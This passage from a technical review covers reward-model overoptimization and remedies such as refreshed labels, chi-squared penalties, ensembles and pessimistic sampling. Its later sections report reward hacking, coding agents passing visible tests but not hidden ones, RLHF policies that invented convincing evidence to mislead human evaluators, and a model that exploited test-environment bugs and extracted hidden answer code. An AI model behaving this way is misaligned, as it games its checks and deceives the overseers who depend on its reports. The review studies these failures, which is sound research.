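$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1e^{r_2/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_0\exp\!\left(\frac{(r_1+r_2)/2}{\beta/2}\right)$$

in the second. Two rounds are therefore equivalent to optimizing the average of two reward models with half the penalty. If the reward models are the same, moving the reference simply allows the policy to go further. If refitting produces somewhat different errors, averaging cancels some of them, as it did with the five networks of McKinney and colleagues.

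A weaker penalty doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning $\beta$ improved standard PPO but did not make it perform as well as the full method. The averaging effect is still a possible explanation, and it would occur even if every comparison had the same weight. Refitting the reward model with equal weights would be the most direct test, but their ablations do not include it.

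In theory, the reward model should be refitted after every policy update, but longer intervals led to better results, which also fits poorly with the original explanation. The researchers suspect that each reset makes PPO's estimates temporarily unreliable, which could hide a benefit from more frequent correction. For language models, then, there is good evidence that training in stages works but little evidence that the weights are the reason.

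### Where can new information come from?

Reweighting adds no new information about what people prefer, so it can't help with types of response that the old comparisons never included. For those responses, the refreshed model needs labels from another source.

Lang and colleagues' method, reward learning on policy, generates labels from the policy's own outputs. The policy writes ten responses to each instruction, and another language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group is big enough, its highest-scoring response becomes the winner and a random response from another group becomes the loser. The researchers add these pairs to the human comparisons, refit the reward model, and train a new policy, starting from the supervised one.

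The new information is that most of the responses agree. Agreement is a reasonable guide when a question has one right answer, because a policy may make many different mistakes but reach the correct answer repeatedly. It is a poor guide for a poem or advice, where the most common response need not be the best. Relying on agreement can also reinforce overoptimization. If eight of the ten responses contain the same flattering but false claim because the old reward model scored it highly, the method may label that claim the winner.

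In another version, Lang and colleagues add no labels. They train the reward model to represent two responses to the same instruction by what the responses have in common, hoping to discard superficial features. This teaches the model what the policy's outputs look like, but a reward model also has to distinguish between responses to the same instruction. If the training removes too many of their differences, it could also remove differences in quality.

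Both versions did slightly better than PPO in tests with 7-billion-parameter models. On 805 AlpacaFarm instructions, human judges preferred the PPO policy's responses to those of a reference model 55.1% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the version without labels and 57.4% for the version with labels. With simulated judges, the rates were 46.8%, 49.1% and 50.2%. A win rate on 805 instructions has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the human results are compatible with little or no improvement.

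Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the version with generated labels and found it less successful. It did worse than standard PPO in three of four comparisons, and on summarization with the smallest model its win rate varied by 9.7 points between seeds. They had no public code, so their reimplementation may differ from the original in important ways. Still, we would expect mixed results if agreement among responses is informative for some tasks and misleading for others.

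Process reward models are easier to refresh when a program can check the final answer, because developers can get new labels by having the current policy complete partial solutions. This removes the policy mismatch that Qiao and colleagues describe, but takes more compute. Reweighting old labels can't remove the mismatch, because each label still reflects how often the earlier policy succeeded.

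## Do robust objectives keep the scores usable away from the data?

A robust objective keeps the comparisons as they are and changes what the policy maximizes. Instead of trusting one fitted reward, the optimizer considers every reward function consistent with the data and chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable one. Write $\mathcal R$ for that set of reward functions and $\mu$ for the sampling policy. The general form is

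$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}[r(x,y)]\Big).$$

The second term is necessary because subtracting any constant from every score gives another reward function consistent with the comparisons, so the minimum would otherwise be unbounded below. With this term, the sampling policy gets zero under every reward function, so the best worst case is never negative. If the true reward belongs to $\mathcal R$, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the sampling policy. Learning theorists call this approach pessimism.

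Suppose we know from the data that response $a$ is worth 1 point more than the sampling policy's average, but only that response $b$ is worth between −2 and 6 points relative to that average. The robust choice is $a$, because its worst case is 1 and $b$'s is −2, even though the middle of $b$'s range is 2.

Nobody can search all the neural networks that fit a dataset, so practical methods replace $\mathcal R$ with something simpler. Some assume a limit on the size of the reward model's errors, some use a few fitted models, and others look for the responses most likely to expose a mistake.

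### Which errors does a penalty cover?

The familiar KL penalty is already a worst-case objective. Let $\hat r$ be the fitted reward and $f(y)$ the amount by which it overrates response $y$. A standard identity, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\;=\;\min_{f:\;\mathbb E_\mu[e^{f/\beta}]\le 1}\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-f].$$

The penalty thus accounts for every pattern of overrating that meets the condition written under the minimum. For a response with probability $p$ under $\mu$, the condition limits the overrating to $\beta\log(1/p)$. At $\beta=0.1$, a one-in-a-million response can be at most 1.4 points too high. In the earlier example, such a response scored 10 points too high, which is far outside this limit.

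Fitting a reward model controls something else, namely the average error over the sampling policy's responses. Suppose the errors average zero and have a root-mean-square size of $\varepsilon$. The worst case over all such errors is

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)},\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}-1\Big)^2\right].$$

This is the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the density ratio itself, whereas KL divergence depends on the ratio's logarithm. An error with root-mean-square size $\varepsilon$ can overrate a response of probability $p$ by about $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$, which is 10 points for a one-in-a-million response when $\varepsilon=0.01$. The error in the earlier example has a root-mean-square size of almost exactly 0.01, so a chi-squared penalty covers it.

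The two penalties also lead to very different policies. The KL penalty gives the exponential factor $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ used in earlier examples, but if the penalty is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}=\max\Big(0,\;1+\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential has become a straight line. For small score differences the two policies nearly coincide, so it is fair to compare them at the same $\beta$. The table does this at $\beta=0.1$ for a one-in-a-million response when all other responses have equal scores.

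| Lead of the rare response | Its probability with a KL penalty | Its probability with a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015% | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.0011% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.0021% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.010% |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a training method on this difference. Their central lemma says that chi-squared divergence limits how badly a reward model's accuracy can deteriorate on a new policy. In simplified form, with $C_\pi=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ and $r^*$ for the true reward,

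$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big|\hat r-r^*\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}.$$

The error grows with the square root of $C_\pi$, but the penalty grows with $C_\pi$ itself, so the error can exceed the penalty by at most $\varepsilon^2/2\beta$ however far the policy moves, apart from a constant that cancels when comparing policies. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the resulting policy is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$ worse than any particular competitor $\pi^*$.

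This guarantee is only useful for competitors that the data cover. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a competitor that always gives an answer the sampling policy gives 10% of the time has $C=10$, and the shortfall is at most 0.63. If the sampling policy gives that answer once in 10,000 times, the upper bound on the shortfall is 20, which is useless for rewards that range over a few points.

The full theorem also assumes, in effect, that the reward model can represent the true reward. Its error bound contains the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. The factor is about 22,000 when $R = 5$. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a large score gap produces nearly unanimous choices, which contain little information about the gap's size.

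### When the data cannot settle the question

Huang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small problem. Half the time, a sampling policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5. Two rare answers each have probability $1/2n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One of them is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all remaining answers. The developers know that one rare answer is excellent but must learn from the data which one.

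With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the reward model may get the two answers the wrong way round. The table shows the true reward when it does. The sampling policy averages 0.25.

| $\beta$ | True reward with a KL penalty | True reward with a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.375 |
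| 0.2 | 0.457 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.433 | 0.498 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.497 |
| 0.02 | below 0.001 | 0.493 |

A strong penalty keeps the KL policy close to the mediocre sampling policy, while a weak one lets it switch to the worthless rare answer. Its best result is about 0.47, at $\beta\approx0.15$. The chi-squared policy stays close to 0.5 over a tenfold range of $\beta$. It never finds the answer worth 1, but no method could do so reliably from these data.

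The training method χPO modifies direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi/\mu)$ as the reward of a response and fits the policy to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. χPO uses $\beta(\pi/\mu+\log(\pi/\mu))$ instead. The added ratio comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because it keeps every probability above zero, which is necessary for writing the reward in terms of the policy.

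GPT-4o judged a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries of Reddit posts against a baseline. The figures are win rates averaged over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO settings, in the first row, the difference is well within the noise. A weak penalty or long training does much less harm with χPO, but it still lost over 8 points between one pass and four at $\beta=0.05$, so it did not remove overoptimization. These results support using the penalty to protect against poor settings, but they don't show that it raises the best achievable quality by much.

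The guarantee also depends on people's preferences fitting a single set of scores. If preferences can be cyclic, developers can instead look for a policy that no other policy beats, as Munos and colleagues do. Huang and colleagues prove that it is then not enough for the data to cover that policy well. In their counterexample, a substantial error remains however many comparisons the developers collect. Showing that no other policy beats it requires evidence about its challengers, some of which the data may not cover. A repeated version of χPO works under the stronger condition that, for any policy, the data cover a strategy that does nearly as well against it as the best one does.

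### How much reward does caution forgo?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) models uncertainty about the true reward by assuming only that a proxy reward, learned or handwritten, has a known correlation $\rho$ with it on the behavior of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

A short calculation gives the worst case. Put both rewards on a scale where they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the imperfect reward $P$. The true reward equals $\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,U$, where $U$ has no correlation with $P$ and is otherwise unknown. When $U$ is as unfavorable as possible, the change in true reward is

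$$\rho\,\mathbb E_\pi[P]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)-\mathbb E_\pi[P]^2}.$$

The subtraction inside the root removes the part of the policy's movement that follows $P$, since the correlation already accounts for that part. Best-of-$n$ illustrates the formula, with a chi-squared divergence of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ if no scores tie. The table assumes normally distributed scores and gives changes in units of one standard deviation of true reward.

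| $n$ | $\rho=0.8$, $U$ unaffected by selection | $\rho=0.8$, worst case | $\rho=0.4$, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.40 | −0.65 |
| 100 | 2.01 | −1.93 | −5.00 |

With a correlation of 0.8, a cautious developer would stop at four or five samples and accept a guaranteed gain of 0.54. If the reward model's errors are harmless, taking 100 samples would have gained 2.01. Stopping early gives up this larger possible gain in exchange for the guarantee, and developers can't tell from the correlation alone whether they needed the guarantee.

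Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan compared two kinds of penalty on several simulated tasks known to produce reward hacking. One penalizes changes in an agent's actions, and the other penalizes changes in its occupancy measure, meaning how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. The occupancy penalty also accounts for slight changes in action that lead to entirely new situations, and it gave better true reward in every environment. Chi-squared penalties were generally less sensitive to the penalty's strength than KL penalties and often achieved higher true reward.

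A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), directly optimizes the worst-case expression above. The original method used a simpler penalty, without the subtraction inside the root. The researchers compared the two methods in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and watering tomatoes, and in a language-model task where a 70-million-parameter reward model stood in for one with 8 billion parameters. They used five random seeds.

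Their policies had better worst-case reward and were competitive on the known true reward. The worst-case result is unsurprising, because they trained on that quantity and used it to choose $\rho$. For a fairer test on the traffic and pandemic tasks, they kept the trained policies fixed and sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations. The new method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

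Nobody knows $\rho$, because measuring it requires the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. If the real correlation is lower than assumed, the true reward lies outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies. If it is higher, the policy is more conservative than necessary.

In these simulations, the safeguard also relied on another learned model, a classifier that estimated the density ratio by learning to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the reference policy's. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original method had trained this classifier too little, so its policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. More training greatly reduced such visits. Their bound on the classifier's average error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many. The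 ratio is easier to obtain for a language model, because developers can calculate the probability of any given response under both policies.

To limit excessive caution, Liu, Sun and Zheng also tried assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as vehicle speed and the distance between cars. This excludes many implausible rewards from the set, so the policy sacrifices less performance to guard against them. The assumption gave the best worst-case performance across rewards of that form, but the advantage shrank when the true reward used features absent from training and so fell outside the set.

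### Several reward models in place of one

An ensemble approximates the set of rewards consistent with the comparisons by fitting a few models to the same comparisons. The hope is that the models will agree where the data determine the score and disagree elsewhere.

| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar response | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Unfamiliar response | 6, 1, 5, 0, 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
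| Unfamiliar response, shared error | all near 4 | about 4 | about 4 |

The unfamiliar response has the higher mean score, but the familiar one has the higher minimum. A compromise is to subtract a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from their mean. Here the familiar response scores higher only if the multiple exceeds about 0.53. In the last row, all five models have the same error, and the unfamiliar response scores higher under all of these rules.

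Taking the minimum for each response separately can also be more cautious than the worst-case objective requires. Suppose one model gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 3 and 0, a second gives them 0 and 3, and both give $c$ a score of 1. The separate minimums are 0, 0 and 1, so $c$ scores highest. But a policy that writes $a$ and $b$ equally often averages 1.5 under either model, compared with 1 for $c$. The minimum also makes sense only after developers give all the models a common zero. Otherwise, a model that adds 10 to every score would never supply the minimum, so its disagreement would have no effect.

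In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help mitigate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Liu, Sun and Zheng later used the method of Eisenstein and colleagues as a baseline in their language-model test. The baseline improved true reward over the reference policy only slightly and had a lower worst-case reward than their own method. This comparison also calls for caution, because their method was trained to improve worst-case reward. They point out that developers can combine the two approaches by averaging several models and then applying a penalty to the result.

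Shared errors explain why the results vary so much. Averaging helped McKinney and colleagues' new agents in a gridworld, but in Choudhury's household game all the reward models' scores rose together. Averaging five models cuts error by 55% only if their errors are independent. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the cut is only 23%, and adding more models can never raise it above 29%. Developers can make the errors less alike by using different base models or different comparisons, but all the models will miss a type of response that appears in none of the data.

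### Training a reward model to be cautious

Another approach makes the reward model itself more cautious by training it on responses it is likely to overrate. Adv-RM, a method from 2025, does this with adversarial training. It trains a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low, then adds these responses to the comparisons as losers and refits the reward model.

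This method searches for mistakes where an optimizer would find them, and it needs no new human labels. Instead, it assumes that the unusual responses it finds are bad. If one is actually good, refitting trains the reward model to score it too low. The search also relies on disagreement between models, so, like an ensemble, it misses errors that the models share.

Operations researchers and engineers face a similar problem when they design a material or a robot's body from a fixed set of past measurements. An optimizer searching for the best predicted design tends to find one that the model overrates. In 2021, Trabucco and colleagues proposed conservative objective models, which lower the predictions at designs that an optimizer finds and raise them on the measured ones. With $q$ for the distribution of designs that the optimizer finds and $\mu$ for the distribution of the data, a simplified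 version of the loss is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim q}[\hat r(y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}[\hat r(y)]\Big).$$

If each design has its own adjustable score, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat r(y)=r^*(y)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}-1\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, a design ten times as common among the optimizer's choices as in the data loses 0.9 points, while one equally common in both loses nothing. The average deduction over the optimizer's choices is exactly $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\chi^2(q\,\|\,\mu)$. With a conservative model of this kind, the developers have therefore in effect moved a chi-squared penalty from the policy's objective into the scores.

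But the deduction depends on $q$, so the scores are correct only for the optimizer that produced them. With a different optimizer, the conservative model would penalize the wrong designs. A penalty in the policy's objective doesn't have this problem, because it adjusts to whatever policy the developers are training.

### Robustness in decision-focused learning

Decision-focused predictors need protection against noise as well as new situations. A decision loss compares the chosen plan with the plan that would have been best on the recorded day, which may not be best on average. Suppose one route always takes 10 minutes and another averages 9 but took 14 on the recorded day. The loss on that example pushes the predictor toward the route that is slower on average. In 2023, Schutte and colleagues proposed robust losses that better approximate the average decision loss, for instance by also using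 similar examples. If the second route averages 9 minutes across those examples, the loss then favors it. These losses deal with unreliable labels near the data but add no information about plans or conditions missing from the data.

In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) tested how small, deliberate changes to the inputs affect ten decision-focused methods and an ordinary predictor. He trained them on three problems: filling a knapsack, choosing a portfolio, and finding the shortest path across maps from the game *Warcraft*. He then shifted every input feature by up to 0.15 in the direction that would most increase either the prediction error or the decision loss. For the ordinary predictor, he used only the shifts meant to increase prediction error.

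On the portfolio and map problems, the predictions were close to the truth and the decisions changed little under either attack. On the knapsack problem, the predictions were far from the truth even when they led to good decisions, and the attacks did more damage. The methods with the best initial decisions resisted the attack on predictions but were the most vulnerable to the attack on decisions, while the methods with the worst initial decisions showed the opposite pattern. On the map problem, the method with the largest prediction error was also the most affected by both attacks.

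Farhat hypothesizes that good decisions are more fragile when they come from predictions far from the truth. One possible reason is that a decision loss only requires the best plan to rank first, by any margin. A decision-focused predictor may therefore leave almost no margin, while an accurate one reproduces the true margin.

Three problems are too few to establish this, particularly because they differ in much besides accuracy. The attacks on decisions also used each method's own smooth substitute for the decision loss, so a method with an uninformative substitute may have looked robust because the attack on it was weak. The tests are still a reason for caution about reward models, because an optimizer, like an attack, searches for inputs that produce overly favorable outputs. A reward model that only ranks the current responses correctly may have little margin for error.

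### Uncertainty about decisions

KL and chi-squared penalties grow with distance from the data, whether or not the uncertainty there could affect the choice. Liu raises a similar objection to standard distances between distributions, which can be large even when the best plan stays the same. In his example, the cost rises on a route that was already worse. These distances can also be small when the best plan changes. In the two-route problem, suppose the fixed route costs 1 and a planner predicts 0.9 for the rival, which actually costs 1.1. The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual costs is only 0.2, but the planner takes the wrong route, which costs 0.1 more than the fixed one.

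He describes an alternative, developed with Suhan Liu, that pairs predicted costs with true costs and averages the decision loss over the pairs. The optimistic version uses the pairing with the smallest average loss, and the pessimistic version uses the pairing with the largest. The optimistic version is zero if all the costs in both distributions make the same plan best. Its estimation error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of uncertain quantities, whereas the error for many standard distances shrinks much more slowly as that number grows.

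A related test shows when further data can't change a decision. Liu measures how far a predicted cost vector is from the nearest point at which another plan becomes best. If the remaining uncertainty is smaller than that distance, the decision is settled, however inaccurate the prediction is. For a reward model, one could ask which responses might still be best. Suppose the data limit the true rewards of four responses as follows.

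| Response | Plausible true reward | Could it be the best? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 to 3.2 | Yes |
| B | 1.5 to 2.5 | No |
| C | −8 to −2 | No |
| D | −2 to 4 | Yes |

The rewards of C and D are equally uncertain, and if C and D are equally rare, a penalty based on density ratios is the same for both. But the uncertainty about C doesn't affect the choice, because even C's highest plausible reward is below A's lowest. Only D could change the choice, so the next label should compare A with D. Liu gives similar advice for preference labels, recommending prompts where plausible models would lead to different choices, not merely differently scaled scores. That advice needs some adjustment for a policy trained with a KL penalty, because the scale of the scores then affects how far the policy moves.

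If no more labels are available, the choice between A and D depends on what counts as a loss. Under the worst-case objective, the policy always writes A, because A's reward can't fall below 2.8. Decision loss also counts missed opportunities. Always writing D could lose 5.2 points, while always writing A could lose 1.2 if D is really worth 4. Writing D about 19% of the time keeps the largest possible average loss just under 1 point. Minimizing the largest regret this way gives up less of the possible reward outside the data, but the policy may do worse than one that always writes A.

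Such a set is practical when a planner has few enough plans to list. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, and finding those that could be best requires another optimizer. The set also covers only the responses considered when it was built. If a different policy starts writing a fifth response, with a plausible reward between 0 and 9, that response could also be best, so comparing A and D is no longer enough.

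## Do the remedies hold as optimizers get stronger?

An optimizer can get stronger in three ways. It can apply more selection pressure, searching harder for high scores among the responses a policy already produces. The policy can become more capable and find high-scoring behavior that a weaker one would miss. Or the policy can gain a wider range of actions, such as running code as well as writing text. Each change affects refreshing and robust optimization differently.

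### More selection pressure

Best-of-$n$ is the simplest case, because the optimization pressure depends only on $n$. Selection makes a response at most $n$ times as probable, so a comparison between two best-of-$n$ responses becomes at most $n^2$ times as probable. This factor of $n^2$ is the largest weight, $W$, in the error bound of Ackermann and colleagues for reweighted comparisons. Keeping the bound fixed takes $W^2$, or $n^4$, times as many comparisons. For best-of-4, $W$ is 16, so the dataset would have to be 256 times as large.

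This calculation uses an upper bound on the error, so it is not a forecast of how many labels developers would need. Only pairs of the very best responses reach a weight of 16, and most pairs have much smaller weights. Statisticians often estimate how much precision is lost to uneven weights with the effective sample size, which is the number of data points divided by the average squared weight. If no scores tie, the average squared weight of a pair is $\big(n^2/(2n-1)\big)^2$.

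| $n$ | Largest weight of a pair | Factor that keeps the bound fixed | Factor by effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 28 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 million | 2,525 |

By either measure, reweighting old comparisons becomes impractical under strong selection. Labeling new comparisons of the selected responses avoids this problem, because they need no weights. Each new comparison requires generating $2n$ responses instead of two, but still only one label.

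Robust methods face a different limit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how well any method can do when it uses an imperfect reward model to choose a response. Let $\varepsilon$ again be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the original policy's responses, and let $C=1+\chi^2$ measure how poorly that policy covers a better one. The paper's first result is that for every method, and any $C$ of at least 16 that the original policy allows, there is a problem in which the method falls short of the better policy by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$, however much computing it uses. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the better policy always gives an answer that the original one gives 1% of the time, so $C=100$. The worst-case shortfall is then at least 0.25.

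Best-of-$n$ does worse than this limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, its shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n .$$

As $n$ grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is about 1 at $n=10$, 0.19 at $n=160$, and 1 again at $n=10{,}000$, where it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that the rising term is unavoidable for best-of-$n$ in some problems. Even with the best choice of $n$, the bound shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller makes the bound only about 100 times smaller.

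Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, controls caution separately from the amount of computation. It multiplies each response's original probability by $\max\big(0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\big)$, the straight-line rule of the chi-squared penalty. It samples $n$ responses and finds the $\lambda$ for which these multipliers average one. It then samples again, accepts each response with probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, no response can become more than 11 times as probable, even with a million samples.

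For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large $n$. In the example above, the best $\beta$ gives a bound of about 0.09, again ignoring constants. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy didn't fall. But the best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers usually don't know. The method is also safe under more selection pressure because it leaves the extra pressure unused, so beyond a certain $n$, more computing no longer raises the learned score.

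### More capable policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of the effect of capability. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment and for the Atari game Riverraid, and trained policies on them. The largest policies had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as policies became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at some size.

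In the traffic simulation, small policies let a car merge onto the highway by slightly slowing the others, and only larger policies blocked the merging car to keep the average speed high. But in Riverraid, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible mostly worked better with larger policies, because they flew more skillfully and passed more checkpoints. Greater capability is therefore harmful only if it makes possible behavior that the reward scores too highly. The rewards were handwritten and fixed, so these results don't show how often learned rewards have this flaw.

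An abrupt change in the policy's behavior is a problem for refreshing the reward model, because comparisons of a smaller policy's behavior contain no examples of what the larger one will do, and new labels arrive only after the policy has changed.

A smooth increase in optimization can also cause an abrupt change in behavior. Suppose a response has a one-in-a-million probability under the original policy and scores 1 point above all the others. If developers relax a KL penalty from $\beta=0.12$ to $\beta=0.06$, the response's probability rises from 0.4% to 95%. With a chi-squared penalty at the same values of $\beta$, it rises from 0.0009% to 0.0018%. A robust objective can therefore prevent this kind of jump, as long as the original policy rarely produced the behavior.

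Recent tests with learned rewards have had mixed results. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes with two 4-billion-parameter judges, one answer-only and one reasoning. The table shows how much higher the gold rating peaked for policies trained with the answer-only judge than for those trained with the reasoning judge.

| Policy size (parameters) | Advantage in peak Elo rating | 95% interval |
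|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The choice of judge mattered more for larger policies, which fits the idea that a more capable policy exploits a judge's errors more. With the answer-only judge, however, larger policies reached higher gold ratings throughout the period studied, so greater capability did not make that judge fail in that time. The intervals account for chance in the recorded comparisons but not for differences between training runs or any bias in the gold judge.

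*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving according to a much larger gold judge, while judges without reasoning led to severe reward hacking. One possible reason is the length of training. Improvement was slow until about 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapid, whereas Raychev and colleagues compared ratings over about 460 steps. The studies also used different gold judges. A sudden rise in the gold score could mean that the policy learned to write better or that it found a strategy both judges overrate, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two.

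None of this rules out an abrupt threshold for learned rewards. Gao and colleagues found almost the same overoptimization for two policy sizes, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) notes that this contradicted other internal findings by Gao's team, and that two sizes are too few to exclude a threshold like those in the simulations.

Greater capability can also reduce cheating by making honest success easier. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how coding agents do on tests they can see and on hidden tests. Almost all the models, strong and weak, did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two sets because their programs more often met the specification, but even the strongest still had a gap. These tests are programs, not learned reward models, so the result concerns how capable policies behave under an imperfect score rather than how learned scores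 go wrong.

### When labelers err on the new outputs

Refreshing the reward model assumes that people can judge the new policy's outputs as well as they judged the old one's. If they can't, new labels can make the reward model worse. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices scores the wrong answer about 0.41 points higher, and more labels only make this estimate more precise. A robust objective built from the same labels has the same problem, because it guards against uncertainty about labelers' preferences but not against their mistakes.

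Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether optimization makes outputs harder to judge. In their first task, a 7-billion-parameter policy read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained it against two learned reward models, one fitted to judgments of such arguments and one to general chatbot preferences. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter policy wrote programs. They trained it to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

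They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage, and the students had ten minutes for each program. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after training. The gain in approval is in percentage points.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
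|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in human approval | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. The evaluators worked no less hard, since those checking programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the reading policy argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, and the programming policy wrote programs that were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the policies misled people far less often.

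The size of these effects is in doubt. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious problems with the training setup. On the reading task, the reward models received the question, the answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could not check which answer was right. The program also cut the passages so short that the policy lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The policy could therefore improve its score by sounding convincing but not by being correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

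The critics reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, prompts that asked for reasoning, and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to incomplete passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the learned score rose. So completing the passages made a large difference, but the other changes also mattered. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic because human evaluators often can't check everything.

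The human results therefore show that labelers' error rates can rise on an optimized policy's outputs, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. The rerun suggests that the effect depends on whether the reward model can check the facts. So a refresh with a fixed number of new labels may help less if each label takes more time or expertise to get right. Developers could test for this by having experts label some of the new outputs without a time limit and measuring how often ordinary labelers disagree with them.

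### A wider range of actions

A policy that can use a computer may be able to change how its own work is scored. In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

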